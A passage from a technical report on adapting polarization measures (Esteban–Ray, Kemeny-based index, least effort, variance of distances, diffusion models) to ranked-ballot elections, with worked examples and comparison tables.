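The formula counts voters as one group only if they submit identical rankings. That is reasonable with three candidates, but eight candidates can be ranked in 40,320 ways. If 96 voters choose among these rankings at random, the chance that no two ballots match is about 89%.

Suppose all n ballots differ. Each voter's identification is then 1/n, compared with 1/2 in the two-camp case, where the average distance is half the maximum. Dividing one score by the other gives

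score = (4/n) × (average distance / maximum distance)

When every voter is a group of one, the score is proportional to the average distance, as Huremović and Ozkes also note. For rankings, the score is then again a measure that depends only on pairwise majorities. With 96 voters and an average distance of half the maximum, it is 4/96 × 1/2, or about 0.02, whether or not the voters form camps.

For example, suppose 48 voters each submit a different ranking within three swaps of a b c d e f g h, and another 48 submit the reverses of those rankings. Two voters in the same camp disagree about at most 6 of the 28 pairs of candidates, and two from opposite camps disagree about at least 22. Most people would call this electorate highly polarized, and the Kemeny-based index gives it at least 0.78. The Esteban–Ray measure gives it 0.02, about the same as 96 random ballots. If 95 of the voters submitted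 the same ranking and the last one submitted its reverse, the Esteban–Ray score would be 0.04, twice as high as for the electorate with two clear camps, even though the voters would be nearly unanimous.

The score also depends on how many people we ask. Surveying 960 random voters instead of 96 lowers it from about 0.02 to 0.002, even though the population is the same. Squaring the distances does not help, because the identification term causes the problem.

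This weakness also appeared on the opinion scale, where the score of two camps fell by half when half of each camp moved slightly inwards. It is worse for rankings because survey respondents choose from a handful of answers, while voters can rank eight candidates in thousands of ways.

### Letting similar voters identify with each other

Huremović and Ozkes leave differences within groups to future work, and suggest that identification could depend on a group's internal structure. There are several ways to do this for rankings, each requiring a choice that the original formula does not.

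The simplest option is **merging nearby rankings**, so that rankings one swap apart count as the same position. In the first profile of 11 voters, this produces the two blocs, with five and six members. But a b c is one swap from b a c, which is one swap from b c a, and so on around the hexagon. In the second profile, where every corner has voters, this chain puts all 11 in one group and the score falls to 0. A few voters between two large camps could have the same effect.

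**Smoothing** avoids such chains by letting each voter identify with a different set of people. A voter's identification is the share of voters with the same ranking, plus a weighted share of those with similar rankings. The table shows the scores when ballots one swap away count fully, by half or not at all. The two-camp score is again 1.

| Weight of a ballot one swap away | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
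| Two camps | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First profile of 11 voters | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Second profile of 11 voters | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Evenly spread | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |

With only three candidates, smoothing does more harm than good. Half of all possible rankings are within one swap of any given ranking, so if those rankings count at full weight, a voter in an evenly spread electorate identifies with as many people as a voter in one of two equal camps.

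It works much better with eight candidates. If voters identify fully with everyone up to six swaps away, the two loose camps of 48 score 1 and 96 random ballots score about 0.08. Six swaps is about a fifth of the maximum distance, but only 3% of possible rankings are that close to any given ranking. However, the loose camps now score the same as two perfectly united ones. Weights that shrink with distance would restore some of that difference.

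The researcher has to choose a width, meaning how far apart two rankings can be for their holders to still identify with each other, and no established rule exists for choosing it. The rule of thumb that Duclos and colleagues use for incomes applies to distributions close to a bell curve. Their axioms don't help either, because they involve squeezing a group slightly, and a group of rankings can't be squeezed by 1%. It is therefore sensible to report scores for several widths, along with the score that an even spread of rankings would get at each.

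**Clustering first** means sorting voters into groups, placing each group at a central ranking and applying the formula to the groups. *An Extension of a Measure of Polarization* (Esteban, Gradín and Ray, 2007) does something similar for incomes, adapting the measure to data that already come in intervals. Rankings have no such intervals, so an algorithm has to form the groups, for example by finding the best k central rankings.

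The 11 voters score 0.66 with two clusters and 0.51 with four, where each distinct ranking is its own cluster. With three clusters they score 0.64 or 0.62, because two sets of central rankings fit equally well. *An intra-group variance based polarization measure* (2011) includes the number of groups as a separate factor in its formula, alongside identification, alienation and the groups' shares of power.

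Forcing an electorate into two clusters is riskier, because an evenly spread electorate splits into two equal halves around opposite rankings and gets the maximum score of 1. Using the average distance between members of different clusters instead lowers the score to 0.70 for three candidates, but it never falls below 0.5, however many candidates there are. The method needs a penalty for disagreement within clusters, which the Kemeny-based index already includes.

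Tang and co-authors distinguish polarization in a society as a whole from polarization across predefined groups, such as ethnic groups. If voters' parties or regions are on record, we can use those as the groups and measure the average distance between their members' ballots. This requires no clustering, but the score measures polarization between those groups rather than in the electorate as a whole. Two parties whose supporters submit the same mix of ballots are not polarized against each other, even if half of each party's supporters rank the candidates in exactly the opposite order to the other half.

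## Which other measures carry over to rankings?

Any measure that needs only a distance between people can use swap distance instead of distance on a scale, as the Esteban–Ray measure did in the previous section. The results may change, because the set of rankings has a different shape from a scale. Results below without a cited source are this report's own calculations. M is the number of candidate pairs, which is also the largest possible swap distance.

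### Least effort and the missing middle

Aranda and colleagues measure polarization by the least movement, or effort, needed to bring everyone to a single opinion. For rankings, the movements are swaps and the single opinion is a ranking, so plain effort becomes the 1-Kemeny distance.

On a scale from 0 to 1, a population needs at most 1/2 per person of effort to meet, and only two equal camps at the ends need that much. For rankings, the maximum is M/2 swaps per voter. Two opposed camps reach it, but so does an even spread, as Faliszewski and colleagues note. A profile reaches the maximum exactly when voters split 50–50 on every pair of candidates. This is because exchanging two neighbours in the meeting ranking changes the total effort by the majority's margin on that pair. If every pair is tied, all meeting rankings are equally good, and by the reversal identity each takes M/2 swaps per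 voter. If some pair has a majority, the effort differs between rankings. A ranking and its reverse still average M/2, so at least one ranking must take less.

The difference comes from the scale having a middle, which rankings lack. Someone at 0.5 is at most 0.5 away from anyone else, while every ranking has an opposite M swaps away. With three candidates, the rankings form a ring, and when voters are spread evenly around it, every ranking is the same average distance from them.

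Allowing ties creates a middle, but it doesn't help. Duchin and Tapp count half a disagreement when one ballot ranks two candidates and another leaves them tied. A blank ballot, which ties all the candidates, is then M/2 away from every complete ranking. On average, voters with complete rankings would need as much effort to reach it as to reach either of two opposite rankings. On a scale, by contrast, an evenly spread population includes many people who are already close to the midpoint.

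The theorem that connects effort to the two-camp case also fails for rankings, where its formula gives only a lower limit. On a scale, the least effort per person is 1/2 minus the transport distance to two equal camps at the ends. Evenly spread voters with three candidates are on average 2/3 of a swap from two opposed camps, so the same formula would give 1.5 − 0.67 = 0.83 swaps per voter, but the least effort is actually 1.5.

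The measure's two exponents don't solve the problem. Squaring distances makes an even spread score higher than two opposed camps. With three candidates, the lowest average squared distance to a single ranking is 2.5 for the two camps, at a ranking one swap from one camp and two from the other, and 3.17 for an even spread. A size exponent a above 1 does make the two camps score higher. If distances are not squared, the score for an even spread with m candidates is (2/m!)^(a−1) times the two-camp score, the same ratio as for the Esteban–Ray measure with α = a − 1. But the measure then has the same problem as Esteban–Ray with elections in which hardly any ballots match.

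### Variance of distances

Flache and Macy's variance of distances works better. Faliszewski and colleagues already use its square root for approval ballots, and for rankings we only need to replace the distance.

Two equal, opposed camps score M²/4, and no other profile scores as high. Swap distances can't exceed M and their average can't exceed M/2, so the variance reaches M²/4 only if half the distances are 0 and half are M. That requires two equal groups with opposite rankings. For an even spread,

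evenly spread score / two-camp score = 2(2m + 5) / (9m(m − 1))

This is 0.41 for three candidates, 0.24 for four and 0.08 for eight.

The ratio reflects how strongly voters' answers about different pairs of candidates are correlated. In the two-camp case, knowing whether a voter prefers a to b reveals all their other preferences, so every correlation between two answers is 1 or −1. In an even spread, the only correlations come from the requirement that each voter's answers form a ranking. Two thirds of the rankings that put a above b also put a above c, compared with one third of those that put b above a, so the correlation between these two answers is 1/3. Answers about pairs with no candidate in common are uncorrelated.

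The covariance formula from the section on multiple questions adds up squared correlations. Each pair of candidates shares a candidate with 2(m − 2) other pairs. In an even spread, each pair therefore contributes 1 + 2(m − 2)/9, or (2m + 5)/9, to the sum. In the two-camp case, it contributes M. Dividing the first contribution by the second gives the ratio above.

If a voter's answers about different pairs of candidates were independent, Turner and Smaldino's result for random extreme opinions would give an even spread a score of only 1/3 for three candidates and 1/28, or about 0.04, for eight.

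The variance also distinguishes the two profiles of 11 voters with identical majorities. The first, with its two blocs, scores 0.56 of the maximum, and the second scores 0.41, barely more than an even spread would. The Esteban–Ray measure scored the previous section's two loose camps of 48 voters about the same as 96 random ballots, but the variance gives the camps at least 0.33 and the random ballots about 0.09.

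The variance hardly penalizes unequal camps, which is its main weakness. A 90–10 split between opposite rankings scores 0.59, more than the first profile of 11 voters, while the Kemeny-based polarization index gives it only 0.2. Even a 99–1 split scores 0.08, about the same as an even spread over eight candidates. Anyone who uses the variance should therefore also report the sizes of the camps.

### The Kemeny-based index on an opinion scale

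We can also transfer measures in the other direction. The polarization index of Faliszewski and colleagues is based on the drop in distance when two central rankings replace one. The equivalent on a scale is

drop = least effort to reach one point − least effort for each person to reach the nearer of two points

with both points chosen to make the effort as small as possible. Two camps at 0 and 1 need an effort of 1/2 per person to reach one point and none to reach two, so the drop is 1/2. An even spread needs 1/4 to gather at the midpoint and 1/8 to gather at 0.25 and 0.75, so the drop is 1/8.

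On the five-point scale used earlier, the drop is 0.15 for an even spread, 0.25 for the moderate camps and 0.075 for the lopsided population. The even spread scored higher than the moderate camps on plain effort, but subtracting the effort that remains with two centres reverses that order.

The drop also satisfies all three of Esteban and Ray's axioms, which plain effort does not:

- **Merging two small groups:** Suppose p people are at 0 and there are two groups of q people at x and y, with p at least 2q and the small groups close together. The best single meeting point is 0, which takes an effort of q(x + y) both before and after the merger. With two points, one serves the large group and the other serves both small groups, which takes q(y − x) before the merger and nothing afterwards. The drop rises by q(y − x).
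- **Moving the middle group:** Suppose p people are at 0, q at x and r at y, with p larger than r and x closer to y. The middle group moves a distance t towards y. With two points, the smaller of the two groups on the right joins the other, and this now takes min(q, r) × t less effort. With one point, the effort rises by qt if at least half the population is at 0. Otherwise the best meeting point is the middle group's position, and the effort rises by (p − r)t. The drop rises in both cases.
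- **Emptying the middle:** Suppose p people are at each end and q are halfway between, at distance x from both. If s people move from the middle to each end, the effort to reach one point rises by 2sx. The effort to reach two points is min(p, q) × x, and it can rise by at most sx, because each end group gains only s people. The drop therefore rises by at least sx.

This does not contradict Esteban and Ray's theorem, which covers only measures that add up antagonism between pairs of people. The drop needs no exponent, and it is much less sensitive to small differences within camps. The inward move of 0.01 that halved the Esteban–Ray score of two opposite camps lowers the drop only from 0.50 to 0.49.

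The closest existing measure for opinions is Mehlhaff's cluster-polarization coefficient, but it ignores the overall width of a distribution. It gives two camps at 0.49 and 0.51 its maximum score, while their drop is 0.01, a fiftieth of the largest possible drop.

Like Wolfson's index, however, the drop assumes two sides, so it is a good measure of division into two poles but not of fragmentation. If an evenly spread population gathers into three equally spaced camps, the measure decreases from 0.125 to 0.111.

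### Can rankings spread through a network?

Measures based on social ties are harder to transfer because election data rarely record who knows whom. If a survey collected both ballots and friendships, we could calculate the average swap distance between friends. But the Friedkin–Johnsen model also requires people to average their opinions, and an average of rankings may not be a ranking.

Suppose three people rank a b c, c a b and b c a. If we apply the model to each pair of candidates separately, coding the two possible answers as +1 and −1, the conservation law holds for each pair. But if all three people are friends and each tie has a weight of 2, everyone ends up expressing a preference for a over b, b over c and c over a.

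In *Pairwise Diffusion of Preference Rankings in Social Networks*, Brill, Elkind and colleagues (2016) change rankings one swap at a time, so the result is always a ranking. A person swaps two adjacent candidates in their ranking if most of the people who influence that person prefer the opposite order. The process can stop while the person still disagrees with the majority about some pairs of candidates.

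In their example, a fourth person ranks b a c and is influenced by the three people above. Most of those three prefer a to b, so the fourth person switches to a b c. Most also prefer c to a, but the fourth person can't swap the two because b is between them. If the fourth person had considered a and c first, they would have switched to b c a and stayed there as long as the other three kept their rankings. The outcome therefore depends on the order of the updates as well as on the network and the initial rankings.

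Brill and colleagues prove that the process always stops if influence never runs in a circle. In such networks, some people have no influencers and never change their minds. If these people's rankings are single-peaked and no one's influencers are ever evenly split between two candidates, all the final rankings are single-peaked too. In a ring where each person influences the next, stable profiles are always unanimous. With three candidates, the group can agree on any ranking that does not contradict a preference they all shared at the start. A ring of people who rank a b c, c a b and b c a could therefore settle on c b a, even though none of them started with that ranking.

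Brill and colleagues leave open whether people who update one at a time always have some route to a stable profile when influencers' majorities can be circular. *Majority-based Preference Diffusion on Social Networks* (2023) studies a related process on networks with mutual connections. At each step, either everyone updates, one randomly chosen person updates, or each person updates with a fixed probability. *Borda Aggregation Dynamics of Preference Orderings on Networks* (2026) takes another approach, letting people rank candidates as equal, and warns that turning preferences into numbers can hide the structure of rankings and the discrete steps between them. Under the Borda rule, the three circular rankings above give every candidate the same number of points, so the combined ranking would be a three-way tie.

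These models let researchers calculate polarization before and after people influence each other. But none has a counterpart to the Friedkin–Johnsen equilibrium, which depends only on the ties and people's inner opinions.

### Networks made from the ballots

When the data do not include links between voters, researchers can link similar ballots instead. *Opinion Diffusion and Campaigning on Society Graphs* (Faliszewski, Koutecký and colleagues, 2020) groups voters who have the same ranking and connects groups whose rankings are one swap apart. A group adopts a neighbouring group's ranking if more than half of all the voters in the group and its neighbours combined hold that ranking.

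Their example has 146 voters and three candidates, a, b and c. With one order of updates, 115 voters end up ranking the candidates c a b and 31 rank them a b c, so c has the most first places. With another order, 115 end up with a c b and 31 with c b a, so a has the most. The Kemeny-based index is 0.28 in both cases, because the group sizes are the same and the two groups' rankings are two swaps apart. A polarization score can therefore stay the same even when the order of updates changes the winner.

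This model assumes that people with similar rankings influence each other. That may be plausible, but the ballots provide no evidence for it. A high modularity score on such a network would show that the ballots form clusters, but not that the voters are socially separated.

Random baselines carry over, because searching for the two best central rankings finds camps even in random votes, just as splitting a random network does. With two voters, each gets their own central ranking, so the index equals the distance between their rankings as a share of M. Two random voters therefore score 0.5 on average, however many candidates there are, while voters spread evenly over all possible rankings of 20 candidates score only 0.13.

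A baseline for an election should therefore have the same number of voters and candidates as the real election. Researchers have to decide what else to preserve. Completely random ballots show what the score would be if voters had no shared preferences, but they ignore that some candidates are more popular than others. If researchers know who is friends with whom, they can keep the network and shuffle the ballots among the voters to test whether friends vote more alike than other people.

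### What rankings leave out

Rankings don't show how strongly people feel. Suppose three candidates are at 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 on an opinion scale, half the voters are at 0.48 and half at 0.52, and everyone ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. The two halves submit exactly opposite rankings, so every polarization measure that puts opposed camps highest gives the maximum score, although the voters' opinions are only 0.04 apart. Voters at 0 and 1 would submit the same ballots, so rankings can't distinguish moderate camps from extreme ones, a distinction that matters a lot on a scale. Rankings also have no neutral point, since a voter who ranks two candidates has to prefer one of them.

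The choice of candidates also affects distances. Suppose half the voters rank a b c and half rank b a c. They disagree about one pair out of three, so the Kemeny-based index is 0.33. Now suppose parties nominate several candidates whom everyone ranks next to each other, in the same order:

| Number of candidates from parties A, B and C | Pairs on which the halves disagree | Polarization |
|---|---|---|
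| 1, 1, 1 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| 3, 3, 1 | 9 of 21 | 0.43 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 1 of 10 | 0.10 |

The voters still disagree only about whether party A is better than party B. Extra candidates from A or B inflate the distance between the voters, while extra candidates from party C make the disagreement look less important.

Duchin and Tapp divided the candidates in each of 1,070 Scottish local elections into two groups by how close together voters ranked them, without using party labels. In 855 of these elections, at least one major party had several candidates. One method put candidates from the same party in different groups in eight elections, and the other did so in three. Researchers could use such groups to count each comparison between parties once, instead of once for every pair of candidates, but would then miss any disagreement within parties.

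The choice between swap distance and footrule distance seems to matter less. Duchin and Tapp found the best two central ballots under each distance and got the same pair in 73.5% of the Scottish elections. They also prove that both distances identify the same two camps if the camps are tight and far enough apart. For two equal camps and k-Kemeny clustering, the distance between the centres must be more than 26 times the distance from any voter to their own camp's centre. With eight candidates, two ballots can be at most 28 swaps apart, so every voter would have to be within one swap of a centre. Very few real elections meet that condition, so the Scottish results are better evidence that the two distances usually agree.

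Finally, the number of candidates changes the range of scores. The table below divides every score by the two-camp score for the same setting. Average distance and least effort distinguish two camps from an even spread on the five-point scale, but not among rankings. The other three measures distinguish them in both settings, although their scores for an even spread fall at very different rates as the number of candidates grows. With eight candidates, a score of 0.3 is well above the even-spread score for the variance of distances, but only slightly above it for the drop. The 0.23 for the drop comes from Faliszewski and colleagues, and the other scores were calculated for this report.

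| Population | Average distance | Least effort | Esteban–Ray, α = 1 | Variance of distances | Drop from one centre to two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, either setting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two camps, either setting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale: even spread over five answers | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Scale: moderate camps | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Rankings: even spread, 3 candidates | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
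| Rankings: even spread, 8 candidates | 1 | 1 | 0.00005 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Rankings: first profile of 11 voters | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Rankings: second profile of 11 voters | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
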